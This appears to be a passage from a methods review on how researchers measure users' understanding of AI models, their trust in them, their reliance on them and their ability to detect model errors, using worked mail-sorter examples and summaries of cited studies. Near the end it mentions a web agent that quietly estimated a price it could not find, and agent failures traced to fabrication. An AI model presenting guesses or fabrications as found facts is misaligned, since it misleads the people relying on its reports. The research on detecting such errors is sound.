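Suppose someone predicts which of two folders the sorter will choose for 20 new messages, and gets 14 right. The raw score is 0.70, but tossing a coin would give 0.50 on average. The usual correction is

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. A corrected score of 0.40 corresponds to knowing 8 of the 20 answers, guessing the other 12 and getting 6 of those right. With four equally likely folders, chance would be 0.25, and the same raw score would give a corrected score of 0.60.

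Chance can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If the sorter puts 16 of the 20 messages in baseball, a person who always answers "baseball" scores 0.80 without understanding anything. The researcher should either choose messages that the sorter divides evenly between the folders or use 0.80 as the chance level. Correcting for chance doesn't remove luck, because someone who guesses on all 20 messages in a balanced two-choice test still gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time.

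The gain is the score after an explanation or training session minus the score before it. Suppose someone answers 11 of 20 two-choice questions correctly before the session and 14 after it. The raw score rises from 0.55 to 0.70, a gain of 0.15. Corrected for guessing, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. The corrected gain is twice as large but is no stronger as evidence, because the correction also doubles the random error. A study should therefore state which gain it reports. It should also have a comparison group that takes the test twice without the explanation or training, because people may improve through practice.

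### What the explanations achieved

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the film-review model's outputs and 71% of the income model's, or 0.25 and 0.41 after correction for guessing. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Showing participants a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (95% interval about 1 to 18). None of the other methods clearly improved accuracy, nor did a combination of four methods.

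The evidence is fairly thin even for the two successes. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, some of which reuse the same answers, and we would expect about one false positive among that many. The round with explanations also always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gains. But each estimate was uncertain by roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

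Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test on GPT-4, an older language model. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth call the improvement modest and uneven.

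Accuracy depended much more on the type of alteration. When the researchers changed a word such as "all" to "some", people were already right 82% of the time without an explanation, which is close to a ceiling effect and left little room to improve. When the researchers reversed an assumption in the question, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them. After correction for guessing, the 36% becomes −0.28, which is worse than chance. People seem to have had a definite but wrong expectation about GPT-4, which an average over all the questions would hide.

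Participants' written reasons give some idea of when explanations help. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but sometimes a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

### Scoring the reasons

Participants could guess the classifier's prediction correctly without understanding it, so Kulesza and colleagues graded only their reasons in the EluciDebug study. The classifier in the test had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. A single factor determined which folder it would choose for each new message: an obvious word, a subtle word (one in the training messages with no evident link to the topic), or the number of messages in each folder. A researcher who did not know which version the participant had used gave two points for a correct reason and one for a partly correct reason.

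The scores for each type of question, out of 8 points, are more informative than the total. Users of the full version averaged 7.3 for obvious words, 6.8 for subtle words and 1.8 for folder size, while the label-only group averaged 6.7, 2.8 and 0.6. Most of the difference between the groups came from subtle words, which users of the full version could have read off their sheet of important words.

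The correction results are similarly ambiguous. With the short word list, users of the full version improved the classifier's F1 score by 0.34 percentage points per action, such as labelling a message or changing a word, compared with 0.16 for the label-only group. Understanding may have helped the full-version users choose better corrections, or changing a word, which only they could do, may improve the classifier more than labelling a message does.

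### Understanding before and after steering

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) measured comprehension before and after people changed a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The researchers randomly divided 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers, some still in training, into two groups of 37. The manual group chose which patient measurements the model should use and what range of values to keep. The automated group reviewed ready-made corrections to the training data and chose which to apply.

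Participants each had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. Before and after, they answered questions about what drove its predictions and how those predictions would change under different conditions. They also rated their trust in the system and how well they thought they understood it.

Tested understanding rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automated group (p = 0.093). The two gains did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.68), so the study doesn't show that manual control taught people more. Two groups can improve by similar amounts and still fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. There could still be a modest difference between the methods, since 74 people may be too few to detect one.

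Manual control produced better models, but no detectable advantage in understanding or trust. In the manual group, 84% of participants improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group, and final accuracy was significantly higher. Trust didn't change significantly in either group, and it didn't correlate significantly with the accuracy people achieved.

The gain in understanding is hard to interpret for two reasons. Participants could consult the explanation dashboard during the first test, so their starting scores partly reflect how well they could look things up, and they had less room to improve afterwards. The study also had no group that took both tests without steering, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice.

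### Feeling that one understands

Many studies measure comprehension only by asking people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI decisions with and without text written by a language model. They rated both their understanding and their trust clearly higher with the text. The paper correctly calls these outcomes "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust". A designer could reasonably conclude that people felt better informed, but would need a prediction test to find out whether they were.

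The distinction between felt and tested understanding matters because the two often diverge. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy barely changed. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There might be a small relationship, but ratings are not a sound basis for choosing an explanation method. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire about how predictable a system seems, cites comparative work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

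One likely cause is the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay about people who seek advice from language models, summarises Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on it. People were confident that they knew how objects such as zips and bicycles worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. A researcher can check for this by asking participants to rate their understanding of the system before and after explaining it. If the ratings fall sharply, the first ones were probably inflated.

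Self-ratings are still worth collecting because a person who feels lost may give up on a tool even if they could pass a test on it. Asking for confidence on each prediction is more useful than asking once at the end, since the researcher can then see whether people are less confident when they are wrong.

### Mechanism or behaviour

Researchers disagree about which kind of understanding a user needs. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that users need to understand a model's behaviour rather than its internal workings. People can use a fridge's controls without knowing how refrigeration works, and nobody can memorise the billions of numbers in a language model.

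In one experiment, each of 1,250 people saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. They practised with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed if the idea behind the ranking came readily to mind, if it was a single idea, and if the person and the algorithm applied it in the same way. For the five algorithms that met all three conditions, people were right 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. After correction for guessing, the scores are 0.70 and 0.08. People predicted rankings based on a language model's ratings of writing quality much better than simple rankings by the proportion of commas, so a complicated mechanism need not make behaviour hard to predict.

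Part of the difference came from the design, because several of the other algorithms included random noise that even someone who knew the exact formula could not have predicted. Language models whose answers vary raise the same problem, and running each test question repeatedly can show the best score a user could get.

Participants also described the algorithm in their own words, and two researchers, who agreed closely, graded each description from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). People with a completely correct description predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly. But about 100 people, or 8% of all participants, got at least 80% right with a description that matched poorly or not at all, compared with 133 people whose descriptions matched well. For example, when the algorithm ranked posts by likes, many people mentioned retweets, replies or views, which tend to be high on the same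 posts.

These people probably understand the algorithm well enough for everyday browsing. Their idea will fail on a post that many people like and few share, but a test made up of typical posts may not include one. A test can reveal the misunderstanding by including cases where the right idea and the common wrong idea give different answers. For the mail sorter, this could be a message whose words point weakly to hockey when the baseball folder is much larger.

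The case for understanding the mechanism is stronger when people have to change the model. Kulesza and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with better mental models were also better at controlling the system. For example, a person who doesn't know that folder size affects predictions can't foresee that labelling fifty baseball messages will pull other messages towards baseball. But people only need to understand the parts of the mechanism that their actions affect. Someone who only approves or rejects outputs may not need to understand the mechanism at all, provided they can predict what the model will do in the cases they will meet, including rare cases where a mistake would be serious.

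### Prompts and agents

People can't predict a chatbot's reply word for word, so researchers often ask them to predict something broader about its behavior. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted, from 0 to 10, how strongly it would show various traits. The researchers compared these predictions with patterns in the model's internal activity that they associated with each trait. By this measure, participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. If those patterns don't match how the chatbot behaves in conversation, some of the apparent errors may come from the measure rather than the participants.

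Another approach is to ask users how often the system will be right. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. This method works even when many outputs would be acceptable, but a person can guess the overall accuracy correctly without knowing which questions the AI will get wrong.

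Much of the evidence on how well users understand agents still comes from observation and interviews. The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) often misjudged what the agents could do. Some thought they had to break a task into steps and hand them over one at a time, while others were surprised that an agent could research and organise a whole slide presentation. The study did not score these beliefs against a set of new tasks. The methods are still developing, and the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) was devoted to them.

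Researchers could adapt forward simulation to agents by asking about consequences that matter to the user. For example, after watching an agent book two trips, a participant could predict whether it will ask for approval before paying for a third, different trip. Because an agent may act differently each time, the researcher would run the third task ten times, and the participant would predict how many runs include a request for approval. If the participant says nine and the agent asks in four, the participant has overestimated by five runs and expects far more protection than the agent provides.

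## Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, because it is an attitude, but they have to observe reliance, because it is behaviour. A person can distrust a mail sorter and still let it file every message because they have no time to do it themselves. Someone else can think highly of the same sorter and still open every folder because they could lose a client over one lost message.

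*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) uses Lee and See's definition of trust, the most common in this field, which requires that the outcome be uncertain and that the person have something to lose. In many studies, participants have nothing to lose. Someone who uses a model to sort strangers' hockey posts is not harmed by its mistakes, so their trust rating may be a poor guide to whether they would trust it with their own mail.

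Researchers often mix up trust and reliance. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, lists the share of recommendations that users accept as a measure of trust and as a way to detect overreliance. This share can't reveal overreliance on its own, because accepting 90% of recommendations is sensible if nearly all of them are good but worrying if half are bad.

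### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the questionnaire, points out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but did not report how they turned them into the sentences in the finished questionnaire.

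When Jian and colleagues developed their twelve-item trust questionnaire, they found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust answers, so that a 6 on the seven-point scale becomes a 2, and average all twelve answers into one trust score. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this single score works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. For each person, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

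The questionnaire distinguished good systems from bad ones. When the chatbot answered correctly, average trust was 4.57 and average distrust was 2.31. When it did not, average trust was 2.00 and average distrust was 4.81. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites, and a model that separated them fit the answers better than a model with one underlying attitude. The two-part model scored 0.952 on the comparative fit index, which should reach at least 0.95, while the single-attitude model scored 0.887. However, the two-part model missed another common standard, with an RMSEA of 0.103 against a target of below 0.06.

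Combining trust and distrust into a single score can give people with different attitudes the same result. Suppose someone who has never used a chatbot, and has hardly any opinion of it yet, answers 2 to all twelve statements. Reversing the distrust answers gives an average of 44/12, or about 3.7. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of an experienced user who might trust the chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. If this user, who has strong reasons for both attitudes, averages 4.0 on the trust statements and 4.8 on the distrust statements, the combined score is also about 3.7.

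Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. A 2008 analysis by Spain and colleagues, summarised in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), had already found two separate but related attitudes in answers about automation. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that distrust may look like a separate attitude only because the distrust statements are all negative, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, which is evidence against that explanation, although a general habit of agreeing with positive statements could also contribute to the difference. Reporting two scores is safer either way, since readers can still combine them.

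Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original version of the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups who answered the same questionnaire is more informative, because the skew should affect both.

Rewording a questionnaire creates further problems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" is a small change, but *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) replaced "the system" with "the explanation", so participants had to rate the statement "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation". Explanations don't make decisions, so some participants may have rated the model instead. *Metrics for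 Explainable AI* (2018) describes a questionnaire on trust in medical diagnostic instruments whose items were about the healthcare provider.

Newer questionnaires divide trust differently. The eleven-item Trust in AI Scale, which Choung and colleagues published in 2023, separates human-like trust (whether the AI seems well-meaning and honest) from functionality trust (whether it seems competent). *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether to score good intentions and honesty separately, but kept them together because answers about them correlated at 0.966. The human-like and functionality scores were both highly consistent, at 0.94 and 0.95 out of 1, meaning that people answered related statements similarly. This does not establish that the statements measure trust, because eleven versions of "I like this system" would also get consistent answers. *Revisiting Trust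 in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) tried to cover more aspects of trust. It started with 63 items from earlier questionnaires and used twelve interviews and two focus groups to find out what those items had missed.

Researchers with only a dozen participants can't determine which questionnaire is best. They can use an existing one with as few changes as possible, report trust and distrust separately, and publish the answers so that others can pool them. They can also ask people to estimate the sorter's accuracy, as in the experiment with trivia questions, because they can check an estimate, unlike a trust rating, against the sorter's results.

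### Why more acceptance can be worse

In a hypothetical study, two people each receive 100 recommendations from the mail sorter, 80 of which are correct. There are only two folders, so rejecting a recommendation gives the right answer exactly when the recommendation is wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
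| All recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Correct final answers, out of 100 | 72 + 2 = 74 | 76 + 16 = 92 |
| Overreliance | 18/20 = 90% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Underreliance | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. User A agrees with the sorter more often but gets 18 fewer answers right. A accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so A's decisions are unrelated to whether the sorter is right. A would have done better by accepting everything, which would have given 80 correct answers.

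The denominators matter here. If a researcher divides A's 18 wrong acceptances by all 90 acceptances, the result is 20%, which sounds much less serious than 90%. Both figures are correct, but only the 90% shows how rarely A stopped a wrong recommendation. (Studies of error-finding turn similar counts into hit and false-alarm rates.)

User A might well give the sorter a higher trust rating than user B, and a study that treated trust as the goal would count A as the success. The goal should be calibration, meaning that people's trust matches how well the system works. A study can test this by giving some participants a good model and others a bad one. A design that lowers trust in the bad model is working, whereas a new explanation that raises trust equally in both has made the system more persuasive without helping anyone judge it.

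In interactive machine learning, the right amount of reliance changes during the session. Suppose a user trains a model from 60% to 90% accuracy but keeps rejecting 40 of every 100 predictions. At 60% accuracy, all 40 rejections could be right. At 90%, only 10 predictions are wrong, so at least 30 of the rejections must be mistakes. Researchers should therefore measure reliance separately for each stage, using the predictions the user saw at the time.

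### Agreement, switching and checking

Agreement is easy to count, but people can agree with a system without relying on it. For example, someone might sort messages into two categories without ever looking at the system's recommendations. If the person is right 75% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 60% of messages (0.75 × 0.80) and both be wrong on 5% (0.25 × 0.20), so they will agree on 65%.

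Measuring how often participants switch their answers solves part of this problem. Each participant first answers alone, then sees the system's recommendation and gives a final answer. The switch ratio is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the system's recommendation.

Suppose a participant and the sorter disagree on 30 messages, and the sorter is right about 20 of them. The participant switches to the sorter's answer on 15 of those 20 and on 6 of the other 10. The switch ratio is 21/30, or 70%, but it combines 15 corrected mistakes with 6 new ones. Reporting separate rates for when the sorter was right (75%) and wrong (60%) shows that the participant was only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad.

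Switching has drawbacks too. It can't detect overreliance when the person and the sorter make the same mistake, because the person has no reason to switch. Answering first also makes people think about each message before they see the recommendation, whereas in ordinary use the sorter has already filed the message and many people would never form an opinion about it.

Logs can record how long someone looked at an output before accepting it, and whether they opened the message or source behind it. Time alone is ambiguous, since a slow response may mean careful checking, confusion or an interruption, and an expert may spot an error in two seconds. Opening the source is better evidence of checking, though people can open a page without reading it. Rarely checking can be reasonable rather than a sign of overreliance. If a message sorter is right 99 times out of 100 and a misfiled message does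 no harm, opening every message wastes time.

### Trust after giving feedback

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that asking people to correct a model lowered their trust in it, even though people often say they want to be able to make corrections. They recruited 157 people online and excluded four who had judged too many images incorrectly. The remaining 153 reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the system was simulated, and it missed a face or boxed something else in 18 of the 90 images.

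The experiment had a two-by-three between-subjects design. In half the conditions, people could give feedback by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from this between rounds. In the other half, people only marked each image as correct or incorrect, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each half, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 80% to 70%. Everyone saw the same total number of errors.

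After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated three statements about trust from 1 to 7: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as those of a highly competent person, and that it is easy to follow what it does.

People who gave feedback thought the system was less accurate (F(1, 147) = 6.99, p < 0.01, generalised eta squared 0.035) and trusted it less (F(1, 147) = 7.61, p < 0.01, generalised eta squared 0.049) than people who did not. Generalised eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the difference between conditions, so giving feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The difference in trust was moderate, at about 0.45 standard deviations, so many people who gave feedback would still have trusted the system more than many who did not.

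Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that feedback lowered trust whether or not the system improved. Their analysis did not detect any effect of improvement on the size of the drop, but each of the six groups had only about 26 people. The drop could have been noticeably smaller when the system improved, and the experiment could still have missed the difference.

Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw the system improve rated its progress almost two standard deviations higher than those who saw it get worse (d = 1.95). Yet the experiment found no significant effect of the change in accuracy on trust. This may be reasonable, because the system was right on about 80% of the images overall in every condition.

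Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors made them more memorable. A correct image needed only a quick confirmation, while a wrong one took effort to fix. This is plausible, and simply noticing the errors is probably not enough to explain the result, because both groups had to judge every image. But there were other differences between the groups:

- People who gave feedback had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated. The others had no such wait, and irritation could have lowered their ratings.
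- Drawing boxes is more work than marking an image as right or wrong, so people may have resented the extra effort.
- Only the feedback group expected the system to learn from them. In two of the three accuracy conditions it did not improve, which could have been disappointing.

A follow-up study could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same waiting times and adding a group that draws boxes for the researchers without being told that the system will learn. If this group also loses trust, the effort or the attention to errors is enough to explain the effect. If it doesn't, expecting the system to learn is the more likely cause.

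The experiment also can't show that feedback leads to underreliance, because participants could recognise faces well without help and never had to decide whether to use the system's answer. Lower trust would be a problem only if it fell below the level that 80% accuracy justifies. Two of the three trust statements were about the quality of the system's output, so it is unsurprising that trust and perceived accuracy fell together.

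### When people can see the model's reasons

The effect of feedback may depend on how good the model is and whether people see explanations for its predictions. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two online experiments with 180 participants each. They imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed a model's predictions for 20 messages about hockey and baseball. Some saw the three words that mattered most to each prediction, while others saw no explanation. Within each group, some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the labels, and some named three words the model should use.

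The model in the first experiment had learned from 16 emails. It correctly classified 76.5% of test messages and 15 of the 20 that participants saw. Explanations lowered trust, and both kinds of feedback raised it. About three quarters of the people who could give feedback and saw no explanations agreed that they would trust the model, compared with about a third of those who saw explanations but could not give feedback.

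The fall in trust may have been appropriate, because the explanations showed that the model relied on poor words. In written comments, 81% of the people who saw explanations said the model was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. Both groups had seen the same 15 correct and 5 incorrect predictions. The experiment did not measure reliance, so it is unknown whether the explanations made people better at deciding when to accept a prediction.

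The rise in trust with feedback does not necessarily contradict Honeycutt and colleagues' findings, because the two studies asked about different things. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how the system had performed. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's email in future. They had told participants who gave feedback that the model would learn from it once they had reviewed all 20 messages. These participants' optimism had some basis, since the model's accuracy rose to an average of 83.6% with labels and 86.2% with words when the researchers later added the feedback. The studies partly agree on perceived accuracy, since people who suggested words to the weak model rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did.

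Among the 60 participants who gave no feedback, 53% expected the model to correct an earlier mistake by itself. A trust rating about future use can therefore partly reflect a false belief about how the model learns, so a study should ask about that belief separately.

The second experiment used a better model, which classified 94.4% of test messages correctly and 18 of the 20 shown to participants. Neither feedback nor explanations had a clear overall effect on trust this time, but the combination mattered. Nearly nine in ten people trusted the model when they gave no feedback and saw no explanations, compared with about two thirds of those who had to suggest words without seeing explanations. Only these two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback when they can't see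 why the model needs it. The feedback would also have raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points with words and 0.7 with labels.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), seventeen undergraduates watched an annotator teach a model to classify tiny black-and-white images. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. The students saw three sessions of five rounds each, and all three sessions had the same images and predictions. The model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations, while the other two used highlighted pixels as explanations. The highlights settled on the two top corners from the fourth round onwards in the second session, but never did in the third.

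| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to classify correctly | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| It learned the right rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| I want to check ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Belief that the model had learned the right rule rose from 35% to 65% when the explanations highlighted pixels that matched the rule, and fell to 12% when they highlighted pixels that did not, although the predictions were identical. In the third session, the students noticed that the model could be right for the wrong reasons, but a researcher who wanted only to increase trust would see that session as a failure.

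The study was small, however, and the rise from 35% to 65% is a change from 6 students to 11. Every student saw all three sessions, and Teso and Kersting do not report varying the order, so the students may have judged the later sessions by comparison with the first. The students also knew the correct rule, which users of a real model often don't, and they only watched the model being taught.

The last row of the table makes checking harder to use as a measure of distrust. Students were most interested in further checks when they had no explanations, and least interested when the explanations were wrong. Some of those who saw wrong explanations had probably already decided that the model was bad. A person may skip a check because they trust a system completely or because they have given up on it.

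Teso and Kersting also tested whether correcting explanations improves a model, but with simulated users who always gave correct labels and complete corrections. In one test, they trained a model on images of clothing with misleading patches in the corners. Its accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% when every training image came with one extra example in which the patch was random. This shows what a model can gain from perfect corrections, but not whether real users would supply them. The 17 students did not correct any explanations, so the study does not link their trust to any improvement in the model.

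### Checkpoints and the intention to check

Some systems try to prevent overreliance by requiring a person's approval before they continue. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) present CoSLR, a system they built to help researchers review scientific literature. At its three checkpoints, the user must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and validate the final report.

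Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes. They rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as a willingness to accept AI-generated text without verifying it, even though the system has mandatory checkpoints.

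This is at most a stated intention, because participants were asked about trust and the study did not record whether anyone checked a summary against its source. Some of the 22 might check carefully when their own name is on the review, and some of the 19 sceptics might approve everything when a deadline is close. The study also had no version without checkpoints for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the checkpoints made people more or less careful.

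The ratings may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI. People who gave higher ratings also expected CoSLR to save them more time (a correlation of 0.30), although nobody had completed a full review. Islam and colleagues treat their analysis as exploratory and call for studies that observe checking directly.

In a direct test, researchers could ask reviewers to approve or reject summaries of papers for a real review, with some summaries misstating what a paper found. Half the reviewers could approve a summary with one click, and the other half would have to open the cited passage first. Logs would record who in the one-click group opened the sources anyway. For each design, researchers could measure the rates of overreliance (approving wrong summaries) and underreliance (rejecting accurate ones). They could also ask reviewers beforehand whether they intend to check the sources, then measure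 how well those intentions predict what the reviewers do.

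## Measuring whether users can find the model's errors

To show that reviewers approve wrong summaries, a researcher must know which summaries are wrong. The surest way to know is to insert the errors deliberately. In a planted-fault study, the researcher mixes faulty cases with sound ones and asks participants to flag the faulty ones. Flagging a faulty case is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm.

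Planting a fault in a model takes more care than altering an output by hand, because the model may not learn the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could use the tag as a shortcut. To check whether a model had done so, they added the tag to X-rays that it had placed in other age groups. They called a model faulty if the tag moved more than 85% of these X-rays to the pre-puberty group, and sound if every signal they tested moved fewer than 10%.

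The same method works for the mail sorter. The researcher relabels every training message that contains "season" as hockey, retrains the sorter, and checks that adding "season" to baseball messages moves most of them to the hockey folder. Participants should also judge a sorter without planted errors, because otherwise someone who distrusts every model would seem very good at finding faults.

### Noticing an error, explaining it and judging the whole model

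A user can notice an error without knowing its cause, like the hockey fan who spots a misfiled message. Another user may know that the word "season" caused the error and still misjudge whether the sorter is good enough to use, because they don't know how many messages contain the word. A study should therefore ask separately whether the output is right, what caused the error, and whether the participant would use the model. The researcher can score the answers against the correct folder, the planted cause, and an acceptable error rate chosen in advance.

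In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

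Causes are harder to name in long agent runs, because one mistake leads to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of failed runs, reports that people often pick as decisive a step that comes after the wrong belief first entered a plan or a list of facts. The analysis also traced 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification" to five kinds of origin, most often a wrong decision or a fabrication. A participant who wrote "it didn't check its work" would be right about all 44 runs but would not have identified where the error began. Graders could give one point for naming a step that the error affected and two for naming the step where it began.

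### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose the mail sorter has put 10 of 50 messages in the wrong folder. Ana flags 8 of the 10, but also 8 of the 40 messages that are in the right folder. Ben flags nothing. Ana has judged 8 + 32 = 40 messages correctly, and Ben has also judged 40 correctly, because 40 were in the right folder. A study that reported only accuracy would give them the same score.

Ana's hit rate is 8/10, or 80%, and her false-alarm rate is 8/40, or 20%. Researchers combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

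d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 0.84, and 20% gives about −0.84. Ana's d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. Someone who flags faulty and sound messages at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many messages they flag.

Ben's hit and false-alarm rates are equal, at zero, so his answers show no ability to tell faulty messages from sound ones. His d′ can't be calculated directly, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to each total. This gives Ben a d′ of about 0.56, but only because the numbers of faulty and sound messages are unequal. Adding amounts in proportion to those numbers instead gives a d′ of 0.

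Ben may still have had suspicions that he didn't think worth reporting. If participants also rate how sure they are that each message is in the right folder, the researcher can check whether Ben was less sure about the misfiled ones.

d′ measures how well people can tell faulty messages from sound ones, separately from how willing they are to flag a message. Carla, who is more cautious, catches 5 of the 10 faulty messages and wrongly flags 2 of the 40 sound ones. Her d′ is about 1.6, almost the same as Ana's, although she judged 43 of the 50 messages correctly. The measure assumes that people's sense of how wrong a message looks follows two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty messages and one for sound ones, which may not hold for every task. It is also imprecise when calculated for one person from only a few faulty messages. If Ana had caught one more, her d′ would have risen from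 1.7 to 2.1.

### How common the faults are

The share of faulty cases changes how likely a flagged case is to be faulty, even if the user's ability stays the same. The table shows Ana's rates applied to 1,000 messages.

| Share of messages that are faulty | Faulty messages flagged | Sound messages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy of someone who flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
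| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 98% |

Ana is right about 80% of all messages in every row. But if the sorter is 98% accurate, more than nine in ten of her flags would be mistakes, and she might reasonably stop checking.

People's rates will probably change too. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers favour studies with many faults, because a session with one fault in fifty cases provides hardly any data on hits. The hit rate they measure may therefore be higher than users would achieve with a good model in daily use. One remedy is to give separate groups different shares of faulty cases and see how quickly the hit rate falls as faults become rarer. Everyone should receive the same information about how many faults to expect,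 since a participant who works out that half the cases are wrong will start looking for the faults they haven't yet found.

### Warnings and visibility

Asking people to look for faults warns them that there are some, which ordinary users may not suspect. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

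| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
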